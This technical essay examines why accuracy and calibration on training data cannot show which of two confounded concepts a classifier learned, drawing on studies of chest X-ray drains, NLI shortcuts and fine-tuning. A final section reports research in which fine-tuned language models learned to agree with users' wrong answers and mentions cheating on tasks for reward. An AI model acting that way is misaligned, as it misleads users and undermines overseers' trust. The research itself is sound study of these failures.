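Two labels per scan can distinguish the two situations because each scan's label probability is 0.5 in one and either 0 or 1 in the other. When two concepts are perfectly confounded, each picture in the support has the same label probability under both. Suppose that two annotators independently label a smiling face with the word HAPPY, and that each makes a mistake 5% of the time. Each answers "happy" with probability 0.95, whether they are labelling expressions or words. In either case, both answer "happy" with probability 0.9025, they differ with probability 0.095, and both answer "sad" with probability 0.0025. A thousand annotators would not change this, because the distribution of their answers would still be the same for both concepts.

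The proof for matched classifiers also applies to higher-order predictors if the rule g outputs a mixture instead of a single probability. Each entry in the list of results then contains a mixture and k labels. The list is still identical for both predictors, so they have the same kth-order calibration error for every k.

A model could even represent its uncertainty about the two concepts perfectly and show no sign of it on the training distribution. Suppose it gives each concept a probability of 1/2. For a smiling face with HAPPY, both concepts imply a probability of 0.95, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. For a smiling face with SAD, which is outside the training support, one concept implies 0.95 and the other 0.05, and the model puts half its weight on each.

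Labels for a few cross-type pictures would show which concept the annotators are using, but not which one an already trained classifier follows, because that depends on the classifier's own output for such a picture.

### Training a model to report its ignorance

Some methods train a network to output a distribution Q over probabilities, and treat a wide Q as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed that common ways of training such networks give them no incentive to report this uncertainty faithfully. The simplest approach averages an ordinary loss over Q. For the squared error used in the Brier score, with p̄ the mean of Q, the average for a label y is

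E_{p∼Q}[(p − y)²] = (p̄ − y)² + Var_Q(p).

The variance raises the loss whatever the label is, so the best Q has no variance. If a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, the loss is lowest when Q puts all its weight on 0.7. The best Q is the same after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, although there is far more evidence. Bengs and colleagues prove this for every convex loss, including log loss.

Developers often add a penalty for moving Q away from the uniform distribution. The penalty's strength, λ, then largely determines how much uncertainty there is in the network's output. Bengs and colleagues simulated 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and measured the width of the best Q by its entropy, on a scale from 0 to 9.97. The entropy was 0 for λ = 0.00001, 3.44 for λ = 0.1 and 6.53 for λ = 10, even though the amount of evidence was the same.

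Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) then looked for any loss that would do better. They call a second-order scoring rule proper if reporting one's actual belief always gives the lowest expected loss. They prove that no loss has this property under either of two sets of conditions. They conclude only that there "seems to be" no suitable loss, because the conditions don't cover every possible one. They think the most likely reason is that the network outputs a distribution over probabilities but the data contain only labels.

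A short calculation shows the difficulty. Let L(R, y) be the loss for reporting a distribution R when the label is y. For someone whose belief Q has mean p̄, the expected loss is

p̄ L(R, 1) + (1 − p̄) L(R, 0),

which depends on Q only through p̄. One person might be certain that a coin is fair, and another might think it equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both beliefs have p̄ = 1/2, so any report has the same expected loss for both people. No loss can make each person's true belief the only best report.

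These results concern which reports about a model's own ignorance the loss rewards, and they apply even to a single coin, with no rival concept involved. The argument from matched classifiers instead concerns what an evaluator can infer from a model's reports, and it would hold even if every report were faithful. With two labels per input, the expected loss could depend on more than the mean of Q, but the labels would still not distinguish a classifier that reads the expression from one that reads the text.

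### What the tester may see

Premise 3 limits what an evaluator may see. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) orders tests by how much access the evaluator has. In its example, a medical board audits a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives a patient's file with either the real outcome or one drawn at random using the program's predicted probability. The program passes if the board can't tell which it has received.

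Formally, draw an input X from its natural distribution. Let Y be its real outcome, and let Ỹ be a simulated outcome that equals 1 with probability f(X). A tester A is an algorithm that outputs 0 or 1. The predictor f is outcome indistinguishable for a family of testers, up to an error ε, if every A in the family satisfies

| Pr[A(X, Y; f) = 1] − Pr[A(X, Ỹ; f) = 1] | ≤ ε.

The framework thus calls real outcomes indistinguishable from outcomes simulated with a single predictor. It does not compare two predictors with each other. Asking whether a tester can tell an expression reader from a matched text reader is a different task, but the same four levels of access apply:

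| Level in Dwork and colleagues | What the tester sees | Can it tell the matched classifiers apart? |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Inputs and outcomes | No |
| Sample access | Also the predictions for those inputs | No |
| Oracle access | Also predictions for any inputs it chooses | Yes, with one cross-type input |
| Code access | The program itself | Yes, by running it on a cross-type input |

Dwork and colleagues prove that multicalibration is essentially equivalent to outcome indistinguishability at the sample-access level, because each property implies the other for closely related families of groups and testers.

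In their original task, the text reader from the worked example passes at all four levels. Its predictions equal the true probabilities p* on the support, so the simulated labels have the same distribution as the real ones. The difference in the definition is therefore zero for every tester. A tester with the code could detect that the program reads text, but this wouldn't help it tell real labels from simulated ones. Passing even the strictest version of the test on the training distribution is thus no evidence that a classifier follows the intended concept.

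The two tasks also differ in which queries are useful. Dwork and colleagues consider testers that can query the predictor only before seeing the input in question, and can keep only a short summary of the answers. They prove that such queries add nothing to sample access if the family of sample-access testers is large enough. But a single query chosen in advance, such as a smiling face with the word SAD, is enough to identify the concept.

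Dwork and colleagues also show that testers with limited computing power can run much stronger tests with oracle access than with samples alone. They argue that if courts use programs to predict risk, auditors should at least be able to query those programs. For matched classifiers, even a tester with unlimited computing power would need queries, because with only samples from the training distribution it could do no better than guess which concept the classifier follows.

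## Graded features and nearly perfect confounding

Real data rarely satisfy premises 1 and 2 exactly. Some words and smiles are clearer than others, so a real classifier is more confident about some pictures than others. Many real collections also contain a few cross-type pictures. In both cases, results from the training distribution can give some information about which concept the classifier learned.

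### Faint text

Suppose that word and expression still agree on every picture and the labels contain no errors, but the word is faint in 20% of the pictures. A text reader makes out 99% of the clear words and 80% of the faint ones, and its confidence is 0.99 and 0.80 to match. An expression reader misjudges 4.8% of the faces, equally often with faint and clear words, and has a confidence of 0.952 for every picture. The text reader's overall accuracy is

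0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.952,

the same as the expression reader's. Both classifiers have an ECE of 0, because each is right exactly as often as its confidence indicates. When a calibrated classifier makes predictions with confidence p, their average squared error is p(1 − p), so the Brier scores are

text reader: 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.0399,

expression reader: 0.952 × 0.048 = 0.0457.

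The text reader scores better because its predictions are sharper, with lower confidence on the pictures it is most likely to get wrong. But we cannot tell from the two scores which classifier is which, because the scores would swap if all the words were equally legible and 20% of the expressions were slight.

| What varies in clarity | Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
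| Words | Text reader | 0.952 | 0 | 0.0399 | 0.145 |
| Words | Expression reader | 0.952 | 0 | 0.0457 | 0.193 |
| Expressions | Text reader | 0.952 | 0 | 0.0457 | 0.193 |
| Expressions | Expression reader | 0.952 | 0 | 0.0399 | 0.145 |

Someone who knows which pictures have faint words can tell the classifiers apart by comparing their confidence on individual pictures. The text reader's confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.80 on the pictures with faint words, while the expression reader's stays at 0.952. This comparison doesn't require cross-type pictures or the correct labels.

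The argument does not cover this case because premise 2 fails. The two readers are different functions on the support, so individual confidences can reveal which concept the classifier learned, even under perfect confounding. The comparison still satisfies premise 3, since it uses only inputs from the training distribution and the classifier's outputs on them.

The calibration score still doesn't show which concept a classifier learned, even when it is measured separately for faint and clear words, because both classifiers are calibrated in each group. On the faint pictures, the text reader is right 80% of the time and has a confidence of 0.80, while the expression reader is right 95.2% of the time and has a confidence of 0.952.

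### Reading the concept from confidence

To use this method, someone must suspect the text and record how legible it is in each picture. The text's legibility must also vary independently of how clear the faces are. If the faint words are mostly in blurred photographs, a classifier that reads expressions will lose confidence on the same pictures as one that reads the text.

A drop in confidence shows at most that the text affects the classifier's output. A classifier that combined the word with the expression could also show a drop, though a smaller one. If confidence doesn't drop, that is only weak evidence that the classifier ignores the text, because a classifier that reads text well might recognize faint words as easily as clear ones.

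Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, added a watermark to photographs of smiling and unsmiling celebrities. The watermark's opacity ranged from fully transparent to fully opaque and was usually higher on smiling faces. An engineer could use these pictures to test whether a network follows the watermark or the smile. A network that follows the watermark would probably be least confident near half opacity, where the two classes meet, but there is no reason to expect this of a network that follows the smile.

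In medical images, the intended feature can also vary in clarity. A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, leaves a gap between the lung and the chest wall, and a wide gap is easier to see than a narrow one. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022), Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues tested CheXNet, a publicly available chest X-ray network, on 1,476 images with a pneumothorax on one side and 4,782 without one. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores an image with a pneumothorax higher than one without.

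Their hardest test compared images showing a pneumothorax but no chest drain with images showing a drain but no pneumothorax. The AUROC was 0.593 for gaps under 1 cm, 0.483 for gaps of 1 to 2 cm and 0.550 for wider ones, so clearer evidence of the disease did not improve it. When drain and disease went together, the AUROC was between 0.801 and 0.875.

CheXNet probably used the lung as well as the drain. A network that ranked images only by whether they showed a drain would have scored 0 in the first comparison and 1 in the second. Across all the images, CheXNet also did best on the widest gaps, with an AUROC of 0.818.

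For comparison, *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on images in which annotators had outlined the pneumothorax. The network's AUROC was 0.877 overall and 0.966 for gaps over 2 cm. It still detected the disease better when a drain was present (AUROC 0.892, against 0.831 without one), but the difference was no longer significant for gaps over 1 cm. The outlines may not account for all of the improvement, because the network's training images also differed from CheXNet's and included some from the hospital that supplied the test images.

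### When a small share of inputs is cross-type

Let ε now be the probability that an input from the training distribution is cross-type. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) uses the term "spurious ratio" for the share of inputs on which two such rules agree, which is 1 − ε here. Matched classifiers still give identical outputs on all inputs that are not cross-type, which limits how much their scores can differ.

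Accuracy and the Brier score are both averages of a value between 0 and 1 for each input. The two classifiers have the same value on every ordinary input, and their values differ by at most 1 on a cross-type input. The averages therefore differ by at most

(1 − ε) × 0 + ε × 1 = ε.

ECE takes another step because the two classifiers may put the same input in different bins. For each prediction, let r be 1 minus the confidence if the prediction is correct, and 0 minus the confidence if it is wrong, so r is always between −1 and 1. Then

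ECE = Σ_m | E[r × 1(prediction falls in bin m)] |,

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Replacing the expression reader with the text reader changes only the cross-type terms. Each cross-type input may leave one bin, which changes that bin's term by at most its probability, and enter another, which has an effect of at most the same size. The total change is at most 2ε.

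Log loss has no such limit. If the text reader gives probability p to the label its word indicates, it gives only 1 − p to the other label. On a cross-type picture whose label follows the expression, its loss exceeds the expression reader's by

ln(p / (1 − p)).

This is 2.9 for p = 0.95, 6.9 for p = 0.999 and 13.8 for p = 0.999999. If p is exactly 1, one such picture makes the text reader's log loss infinite.

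The table compares these limits with the worked example, in which 5% of the labels are wrong and both classifiers have a confidence of 0.95.

| Score | Largest possible difference | Difference in the worked example | The same at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | ε | 0.90ε | 0.0009 |
| Brier score | ε | 0.81ε | 0.0008 |
| ECE | 2ε | 0.90ε | 0.0009 |
| Log loss | No limit | 2.65ε | 0.0027 |

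Differences this small are hard to detect. With 10,000 held-out pictures, an accuracy of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.0022, more than twice the gap of 0.0009 between the two readers. An engineer would need about 235,000 pictures to reduce the standard error to half the gap. Even then, the engineer has only one classifier and usually doesn't know what its matched counterpart would score.

An unusually high log loss also doesn't show which concept the classifier learned. A very confident classifier that uses the text has a large loss on a cross-type picture, but an equally confident one that uses the expression has the same loss on an ordinary picture with a wrong label.

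### Finding a cross-type input

It's more efficient to look for the cross-type pictures themselves. A sample of n pictures contains none with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε.

At ε = 0.001, that is about 3,000 pictures. If none of 3,000 pictures is cross-type, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the share of cross-type pictures is at most about 0.1%, but not that it is zero.

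Finding a cross-type picture also requires someone to check both the word and the face. With 5% label errors, either reader gets about 150 of the 3,000 pictures wrong, and a single cross-type picture adds at most one more mistake, which is too few to notice in the total. A person who went through the text reader's mistakes could spot it, though. To collect about 50 cross-type pictures, enough for a rough estimate of accuracy on them, the engineer would need around 50,000 pictures.

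Delzer and Bender's experiments show how misleading a handful of cross-type images can be. They built several datasets of 1,000 images each, in which 2% of each class was cross-type. They used 800 images for training and 200 for validation, so the validation set had only four cross-type images, two of each kind. They then tested the networks on thousands of images in which all four combinations were equally common.

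| Dataset | Intended concept | Rival concept | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Balanced test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 100% | 97.5% | 51.1% |
| Smiling | Smile | Opacity of the watermark | 89.8% | 94.0% | 51.3% |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue sample | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 100% | 99.0% | 55.3% |

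On Squares, the network misclassified five of the 200 validation images, including all four cross-type images. A classifier that identified the background perfectly and used nothing else would have misclassified only those four and scored 98%. The network would have looked like a good classifier to anyone who checked only its overall accuracy of 97.5%.

On Camelyon17, the network made two mistakes, both on the same kind of cross-type image. It classified both images of the other kind correctly, so a check by group would have suggested that it had trouble with only one combination. On the balanced test, with 1,700 images per combination, its average accuracy was close to chance, and its accuracy on its worst group was only 9.2%.

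### Memorised exceptions

A classifier that used only the background could not have scored 100% on the Squares training images, because it would have got the 16 cross-type images wrong. The network had learned these exceptions individually, so its output on a training image depended on more than the rival concept. This is another way for premise 2 to fail.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, studied how this happens using inputs that each contain an intended feature that predicts the label, a rival feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time in training, and a set of random numbers unique to that example. They made the rival feature five times as large so that the network would learn it faster. Without the random numbers, the network learned the rival feature first but then had to learn the intended one to get the exceptions right. When the random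 numbers were included, the network used them to recognise each exception, and the loss fell to zero without it learning the intended feature.

They also proved a version of this for linear classifiers. In the limit of a large training set, and under certain conditions on the sizes of the features, the classifier gets every training example right whether or not there are random numbers. On new examples, it follows the intended feature without the random numbers and the rival feature with them. Perfect accuracy on the training set, even on its cross-type examples, is therefore compatible with either concept.

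*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) suggests that training favours the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. In its simulations, networks relied on the rival feature and memorised the exceptions only when the exceptions were few and the rival feature was less noisy than the intended one.

Under this hypothesis, the effect of rare exceptions depends on how often a graded feature is too faint to read. Suppose that 2% of the pictures are cross-type, and that 5% of the faces have an expression too slight to read, while every word is clear. A text reader would have to memorise the 2%, and an expression reader the 5%, so training would favour the text reader. If 10% of the pictures were cross-type, training would favour the expression reader.

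### Calibration within drain groups

Chest drains are a well-studied shortcut, but they are far from perfectly confounded with pneumothorax. In the hospital data of Rudolph and colleagues, 73% of the images with pneumothorax and 13% of the others showed a drain, so 16% of all images were cross-type, with either the disease or a drain but not both. The cross-type share was 45% in a test set of 25,596 images from the US National Institutes of Health, calculated from counts in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), though a program produced many of the drain labels.

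Kina and Petersen's recalibration method separates images with a drain from images without one. They selected their training images so that 75% of those with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of those without a pneumothorax had no drain. They argue that ordinary training makes a network calibrated within each drain group. If half of the images have a pneumothorax, it is present in 75% of those with a drain and 25% of those without. A network that detected only the drain could output 0.75 for images with a drain and 0.25 for the rest, and it would be calibrated in both groups.

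This part of their argument rests on a theorem by Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. It concerns the calibration gap, the average difference between a classifier's output and the actual frequency of the label among inputs with that output in the same group. Let Δ be the amount by which the classifier's expected Brier score exceeds the lowest achievable one. For a group that makes up a share q of the inputs, the calibration gap is at most

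2√(Δ/q).

A classifier with a nearly optimal Brier score is therefore well calibrated in every large group, even if the training procedure did not use information about the groups.

The theorem does not constrain the gap on rare cross-type inputs. In the worked example, the text reader has Δ = 0.81ε, and the cross-type pictures make up a share q = ε. The bound is 2√0.81 = 1.8 for every ε, but the gap can never exceed 1. The text reader's actual gap on these pictures is 0.90.

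Reliance on the drain became visible when Kina and Petersen changed the mix of images. Their test set had equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and disease, so half of the images in each drain group showed the disease. A network that still output 0.75 for images with a drain and 0.25 for the rest would overestimate the probability of disease in the first group and underestimate it in the second. They found this pattern in a classifier built on MedImageInsight, a large pretrained model for medical images.

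The pattern may not appear where drain and disease are only weakly linked. Pedersen and colleagues tested a classifier built from MedCLIP, another pretrained model, on the National Institutes of Health images, where 14% of images with a drain and 7% of those without one showed a pneumothorax. The classifier was overconfident in both groups, and slightly better calibrated on images with a drain.

### How recalibration within groups helps

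Kina and Petersen's correction removes the part of a score that comes from the frequency of the disease in each drain group. Suppose that a healthy patient with a drain gets a score of 0.60 and a patient with a pneumothorax but no drain gets 0.50. The scores rank the healthy patient higher. With group frequencies of 0.75 and 0.25, the adjustment to a common frequency of 1/2 gives

(0.60/0.75) / (0.60/0.75 + 0.40/0.25) = 0.33 for the healthy patient,

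(0.50/0.25) / (0.50/0.25 + 0.50/0.75) = 0.75 for the patient with the disease.

The order is now correct. Many such reversals raised the AUROC of the ordinarily trained network from 0.23 to 0.73 on images where drain and disease disagreed. Performance fell on images where they agreed, because the adjustment removed a signal that had been useful there.

The improvement shows that this network's scores depended on more than the drain. If they had depended only on the drain, every image in a drain group would have received the same score, so all the adjusted scores would be 0.5 and so would the AUROC. For the AUROC to reach 0.73, the scores must also have varied with signs of the disease within each group. Kina and Petersen likewise conclude that the network still represented diagnostic features.

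Their test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and disease, so each AUROC is based on 50 images. The adjustment can also overcorrect. For the classifier built on MedImageInsight, it raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.90 on images where drain and disease disagreed and lowered it from 0.90 to 0.73 on images where they agreed, so the classifier then did better on the images that had been harder for it.

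### Complete alignment

When every training image with a pneumothorax shows a drain and no other image does, the frequency of the disease is 1 among images with a drain and 0 among the rest, so the method's formula divides by zero. (The worked example avoided this only because 5% of its labels were wrong.) Fitting a recalibration map to each drain group fails too. Because every image with a drain shows the disease, a map that turns all scores in that group into 1 fits perfectly, but it discards whatever the network had detected in the lungs.

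They also propose a training penalty that applies when images with a drain get a different average score from images of the same class without one. Under complete alignment, no class contains both kinds of image, so this comparison can't be made.

Nearly perfect confounding is almost as bad in practice as perfect confounding. The validation set for these experiments had 577 images. At ε = 0.001, a set that size would contain 0.6 cross-type images on average, and most sets would contain none.

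Errors in the drain labels can hide perfect confounding by creating apparent exceptions, and the recalibration map would then be fitted to those errors. Kina and Petersen took most of their labels from a program with an AUROC of 0.84 and kept only its most confident predictions. Pedersen and colleagues examined five images from their own data and found drains in three that a program had labelled as having none.

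Many other corrections for shortcuts also need cross-type examples. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that several earlier methods all fail when the shortcut is completely correlated with the label. Of the five methods that Delzer and Bender compared, four need cross-type examples. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters training images until the network's prediction changes, and a person or a reliable model then checks whether the correct label has changed too. It can work without existing cross-type examples because it creates its own.

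## What has been observed in trained models

The matched classifiers in the argument each follow one concept by definition, but researchers have to find out which rule a trained network follows. They can, for example, trace its answers back to particular words or test it on sentences where two rules disagree. They can then check whether accuracy or calibration on data from the training distribution would have revealed the rule. In most of these experiments, the rival feature usually matched the label, but in one study it did so in every training example.

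### Cue words in eight text tasks

Bihani and Rayz asked whether better-calibrated language models rely less on shortcuts. They fine-tuned five pretrained models (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and BART) separately on each of eight text-classification tasks.

They identified shortcuts in two steps. A method called integrated gradients estimated how much each word contributed to an answer, by gradually adding the text to a blank input and tracking the model's output. They kept the three words with the largest contributions. They then measured how strongly each word w goes with each label y in the dataset:

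LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y)).

A word has high local mutual information with a label if it is common and makes that label more likely. A prediction counted as shortcut-cued if its most influential words were in the top 5% for the predicted label by this measure.

The table gives the range across the five models. F1 is an accuracy score from 0 to 100 that balances false alarms against missed cases. The F1 values are calculated from other figures that Bihani and Rayz report.

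| Task | Shortcut-cued predictions | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story (AG News) | 92–97% | 94–95 | 0.01 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 85–97% | 69–94 | 0.02–0.39 |
| Sentiment of a tweet | 73–85% | 67–72 | 0.02–0.09 |
| Emotion in a tweet | 68–79% | 30–77 | 0.03–0.11 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 51–67% | 85–88 | 0.11–0.22 |
| Irony in a tweet | 72–86% | 34–65 | 0.14–0.35 |
| Hate speech in a tweet | 92–95% | 61–63 | 0.36–0.48 |
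| Positive or negative review (SST-2) | 84–89% | 90–95 | 0.44–0.47 |

On AG News, all five models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, although at least 92% of their predictions were shortcut-cued. A model can therefore have a very low calibration error while making heavy use of cue words.

Bihani and Rayz also conclude that better-calibrated models tend to use more shortcuts, but their figures don't support this. If we average over the five models and rank the eight tasks by shortcut use and by ECE, the rank correlation is exactly 0. Averaged over tasks, BERT used shortcuts most (84% of predictions) and BART least (80%), and both had an ECE of 0.20. On CoLA, BERT had the highest shortcut share and the lowest ECE, which fits their conclusion, but on TREC it had the highest share and by far the highest ECE.

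Their conclusion is based on a ratio, F1 divided by the percentage of shortcut-cued predictions, and they treat a low ratio as a sign of heavy reliance on shortcuts. But the ratio also falls when a model makes more mistakes. On the irony task, RoBERTa and DeBERTa had similar shortcut shares, 84% and 86%, but RoBERTa's ratio was 0.40 and DeBERTa's was 0.75 because RoBERTa's F1 was about 34 and DeBERTa's about 65. RoBERTa was also better calibrated, so the ratio makes a difference in accuracy look like a link between calibration and shortcuts.

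The ECE for SST-2 is suspicious, so the task may not be the counterexample that its high shortcut use and high ECE suggest. With two labels, confidence in the predicted label is at least 0.5. A model that is right 95% of the time could have an ECE of 0.47 only if its confidence in most of its correct answers was little more than 0.5, but Bihani and Rayz describe fine-tuned models as overconfident. The calculation may have used the probability of "positive" as the confidence for every review. A confident, correct "negative" would then count as a prediction with confidence near 0 and accuracy near 1. If half the reviews are negative, this alone would produce an ECE close to 0.5. The hate, irony and CoLA tasks also have two labels and could have the same problem, so it is safer not to compare them or SST-2 with the other tasks.

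The remaining four tasks are too few to show a trend, and they differ in difficulty. News stories are easy to sort because words like "president" and "minister" are good evidence of the topic. A model that uses them is usually right, and if it is also confident, its ECE is low.

Some of these cue words are also legitimate evidence. In "This is awesome!", the method counts both the exclamation mark and "awesome" as shortcuts, though Bihani and Rayz acknowledge that "awesome" is more dependable. They separate content words from punctuation and function words, which shows a difference that ECE does not capture. DeBERTa had nearly the same F1 and ECE on TREC and AG News, but it relied more on punctuation and function words on TREC and more on content words on AG News.

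The match between cue words and labels was not measured, but it was not perfect. One model classified a world news story headlined "U.S. Seeks Reconciliation with Oil-Rich Venezuela" as business. The story's words suggested the wrong topic, which makes it a cross-type input in an ordinary dataset.

### Sentence pairs that break a shortcut

A more direct method is to test models on inputs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) did this with seven decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another in 300 pairs from each of two collections. The first, e-SNLI, is a version of SNLI in which annotators also marked the words that explain each label.

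The second, HANS, targets a pattern in ordinary datasets, where a sentence that reuses another's words usually follows from it. HANS includes many pairs where it does not. In its constituent cases, the second sentence is a complete clause of the first. For example, "If the nurse slept, the patient left" does not imply "The nurse slept", so a model that treats every clause of the first sentence as implied will get this pair wrong.

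| Model (billions of parameters) | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI ECE | e-SNLI Brier score | HANS accuracy | HANS ECE | Accuracy on 86 constituent traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya (0.4) | 96.0% | 0.052 | 0.079 | 73.7% | 0.178 | 16.3% |
| Tev1 (0.8) | 86.7% | 0.037 | 0.193 | 67.7% | 0.189 | 20.9% |
| d1 (3) | 91.7% | 0.071 | 0.142 | 94.3% | 0.064 | 88.4% |
| Tev1 (4) | 93.3% | 0.029 | 0.098 | 93.3% | 0.030 | 88.4% |
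| Nimble (9) | 93.7% | 0.024 | 0.092 | 89.3% | 0.087 | 73.3% |
| Clef-Flash (9) | 88.3% | 0.069 | 0.184 | 92.3% | 0.075 | 95.3% |
| Clef (27) | 92.3% | 0.049 | 0.131 | 92.3% | 0.025 | 89.5% |

Laya had the best accuracy and the best Brier score on e-SNLI, but it got only 14 of the 86 traps right, far fewer than it would have by guessing between "follows" and "does not follow". An engineer who chose by ECE would have picked Nimble, which did worst on the traps among the five larger models. The model with the highest ECE on e-SNLI, d1, had the highest accuracy on HANS. (With only 300 pairs, most of these differences in ECE are within the margin of error.)

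The two Tev1 models are useful to compare because they come from the same company and use the same family of underlying models. Their ECE on e-SNLI differed by only 0.008, but the larger model got 88% of the traps right and the smaller one 21%. Size separated the models that failed the traps from those that mostly passed, but none of the three e-SNLI scores did.

Results on HANS also show that a calibration score can hide a shortcut even when the data contain cross-type inputs. Delaunay recalibrated the models on HANS pairs with temperature scaling, which lowered the smaller Tev1's ECE on HANS from 0.189 to 0.037, the same as its ECE on e-SNLI. The model's answers did not change, so it still fails most of the traps.

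A high score on the traps alone doesn't prove understanding either. Delaunay also tested Gemma4-8B, a general-purpose model, with answers in a structured format. It got 97.7% of the constituent traps right, but mainly because it rarely answered that one sentence followed from another. It correctly identified only 43% of the pairs in which the second sentence did follow. A test for a concept therefore needs cases where the correct answer is yes as well as cases where it is no.

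These results differ from the case in the proof in two ways. In ordinary collections, shared words only tend to go with entailment, so the confounding is imperfect. The seven models also come from five companies, so e-SNLI is only a stand-in for the data each company used. A model might do badly on HANS partly because the dataset's sentences are unfamiliar. But Laya and the smaller Tev1 averaged at least 80% accuracy on the other HANS pairs for both word-overlap and subsequence patterns, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain their failure on the constituent traps.

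### Models that differ only in their random seed

The seven decision models differ in size, design and training. An earlier study, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters and other random choices in training. It trained five copies of BERT from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI. All 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one of the standard MNLI test sets.

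The researchers then ran stress tests, including HANS, each designed to check for a particular weakness. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy on MNLI and its accuracy on HANS was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27. Accuracy on MNLI therefore gave little or no evidence of whether a model used the shortcuts that HANS tests for. The correlation was higher for some other stress tests, reaching 0.43 for one with spelling errors.

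The same study compared calibration directly, using networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The researchers trained ten networks on images from four types of camera, changing only the random seed for fine-tuning. Two of the networks had almost identical calibration curves on each of the four types, but clearly different curves on a fifth type. The researchers concluded that the two networks process images in systematically different ways, which showed only on the new camera type.

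This is close to what the proof predicts, but it doesn't show that the networks followed different concepts. The new camera introduces an unfamiliar feature value rather than a new combination of familiar values, and the study doesn't identify which features each network used.

Equal scores also don't mean that trained networks are matched in the strict sense. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but any two copies disagreed on an average of 16% of the ordinary test images. In principle, these disagreements could help show what each network had learned, even though the overall scores don't.

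In later results, all five of Delaunay's larger models got at least 89% of HANS pairs right, so this shortcut is no longer typical of capable language models. It still appears in small models, including the one with the best accuracy on e-SNLI.

### Fine-tuning data without counterexamples

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, built two sets of fine-tuning data in which the rival rule always gives the right answer. They mainly studied what happens when developers later train a model to agree with itself, but the first stage of their experiments shows which rule models learn from such data. They used seven open language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

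The first set came from restaurant reviews, each with a sentiment score from 0 to 4. Africa and Mani kept only the positive reviews that mention the restaurant's ambiance and the negative ones that don't, so a review mentioned ambiance exactly when it was positive. They fine-tuned the models on 2,019 of these reviews and tested them on 4,279 reviews with the opposite combinations. On average, the models followed the ambiance rule in 40.3% of the test reviews.

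The other set had only about 20 examples, all about the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In each, a user proposes a correct answer and the assistant confirms it. A model could learn either to confirm correct answers or to agree with the user, and both rules fit every example. Africa and Mani then tested the models with wrong answers, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, which is 6. The models agreed with the wrong answer 77.6% of the time on average.

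Both averages may be too high, because Africa and Mani excluded training runs in which a model had not picked up the unwanted behaviour.

The spread between runs shows how cleanly the models followed one rule. Suppose that every model fine-tuned on the reviews used either the ambiance rule or the opinion on all inputs, and that 40.3% of the models used the ambiance rule. The standard deviation between models would then be

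√(0.403 × 0.597) = 0.49,

or 49 percentage points. The actual figure was 9.5 points, so most of the models must have followed the ambiance rule on some reviews and not on others. For the arithmetic examples, the same calculation gives 42 points, and the actual figure was 28.5. Those models differed from one another much more, and some probably came close to following a single rule.

One reason for the mixture in the reviews may be that the scores are more detailed than the rival rule. Whether a review mentions ambiance was perfectly confounded with whether it is positive, but a mention of ambiance can't separate a score of 3 from a score of 4. Training therefore still rewarded the model for using more of the text to predict the exact score.

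Pretraining probably mattered too. The models had already learned from large amounts of general text, which must include favourable reviews that don't mention ambiance, so the concepts were perfectly confounded in the fine-tuning data but not in the models' training as a whole. A network that started from random parameters, like the ones Wimmer and colleagues trained on coloured digits, would have had no such earlier training.

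### Using confidence to choose between answers

The later stages of these experiments tested whether a model's own confidence can be used to train it toward the intended rule. In one of the seven methods that Africa and Mani compared, the model produces three answers to each prompt, and the researchers then train it on the answer to which it gave the highest average log-probability. This method requires no correct labels.

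The method mostly failed to remove the unwanted rules. Agreement with wrong answers decreased in only 4 of 27 runs, and reliance on the ambiance rule decreased in 9 of 27. When the researchers trained models on one answer per prompt, with no selection, agreement with wrong answers changed little on average. They take this as a sign that selection itself makes the problem worse, although the two procedures also generated the answers differently.

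Africa and Mani also checked whether high-scoring answers were more or less likely to show either of two unwanted behaviours, agreeing with users and cheating on tasks to get a high reward. They sorted the answers into ten groups by score. In most cases, the rate of unwanted behaviour varied by less than 10 percentage points between groups, so the answers a model was most confident in were about as likely to show it as the others.

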